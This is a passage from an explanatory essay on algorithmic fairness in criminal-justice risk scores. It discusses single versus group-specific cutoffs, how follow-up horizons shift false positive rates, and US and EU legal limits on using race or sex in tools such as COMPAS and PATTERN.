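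*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* therefore recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. In its example from Broward County, the best cutoff is a 25% risk of violent rearrest, at which detaining four people would prevent one violent crime. Equal FPRs would require cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text reverses these numbers, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard fits only this order.) The paper argues that this could harm both groups, because the court would detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often be Black. It also accepts that separate cutoffs could be justified if detention does more social harm to one group.

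This alternative also depends on the horizon, because pretrial detention prevents crimes only until the case closes. If a defendant has a 25% chance of a violent arrest within two years and the rate is constant, the chance within two months is about 2.4%. In two-month cases, the court would have to detain about 42 such people to prevent one violent arrest, compared with the four implied by the two-year risk. Using a two-year outcome therefore greatly overstates the benefit of a short detention, even if every estimate is accurate.

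### Picking a convenient horizon

Because FPRs depend on the follow-up period, critics can also object to equal FPRs on the grounds that a company could choose whichever period makes its tool look fair. This is a real danger, since the FPR gap between groups A and B in the earlier example reversed between one year and three. A company could choose a period in between and truthfully report nearly equal FPRs.

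Switching to calibration would not solve the problem, because it can also depend on the period, as PATTERN's fading overprediction for Black men showed.

A better solution is to match the horizon to the period during which a flag burdens the person. Suppose an agency supervises a flagged man for one year and police arrest him in month 30. He committed no offense that led to arrest during the year of supervision, so the flag was a mistake for the supervision decision. A three-year FPR would leave him out. The argument about burdens on innocent people therefore gives a reason for choosing a particular *t*, although it is harder to apply when a flag's effects last indefinitely.

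The agency can then check the result against neighboring horizons. If the gap is two points at 12 months but eight at 9 and 15 months, the agency should not call the tool fair based on the 12-month result alone. In some cases, no choice of horizon would make the gap small. For example, PATTERN's FPR was at least 18 points higher for men than for women at all three published horizons.

### Legal limits

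American law treats sex and race differently in risk scoring. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the use of sex in COMPAS because it made the scores more accurate. But Loomis had challenged the practice on due process grounds, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that the court did not decide whether it violated equal protection.

States have different rules on sex in risk assessment. Nguyen and colleagues found that Pennsylvania's rules explicitly allow sex as a risk factor, while a New Jersey statute bars pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. They read the New Jersey law as a ban on using sex in the score, but it could also apply to a tool that ignores sex and overstates women's risk as a result, as COMPAS did in Broward County.

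Policies that use race face a much higher legal barrier. US courts apply "strict scrutiny" to any government policy that classifies people by race, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Separate cutoffs for Black and white defendants would have to pass that test. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, among rules with equal FPRs, those with group-specific cutoffs generally prevent the most crime for a given number of detentions. So the most efficient way to equalize FPRs by race is also one of the hardest to defend in court. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disproportionate effect on one race is relevant but not enough on its own to prove unconstitutional discrimination, so unequal FPRs do not automatically break the law.

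An agency may face less legal risk if it chooses a fairer model and applies the same score and cutoff to everyone. Singh and Castillo's method uses group membership to choose the points, but the finished formula does not need different rules for different groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that fairness methods like this one avoid racial classification and correct an inequality that the model itself adds. A court might still object to using race in training.

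European law is also unsettled on this point. Singh and Castillo describe recidivism tools as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which allows them but requires accuracy and periodic evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues read the Act more strictly and think it probably prohibits demographic features as inputs.

None of the American rules that Nguyen and colleagues quote sets a fixed number of months or years for a fairness test. California comes closest, because its definition of validation for pretrial tools ends follow-up when the court decides the case.
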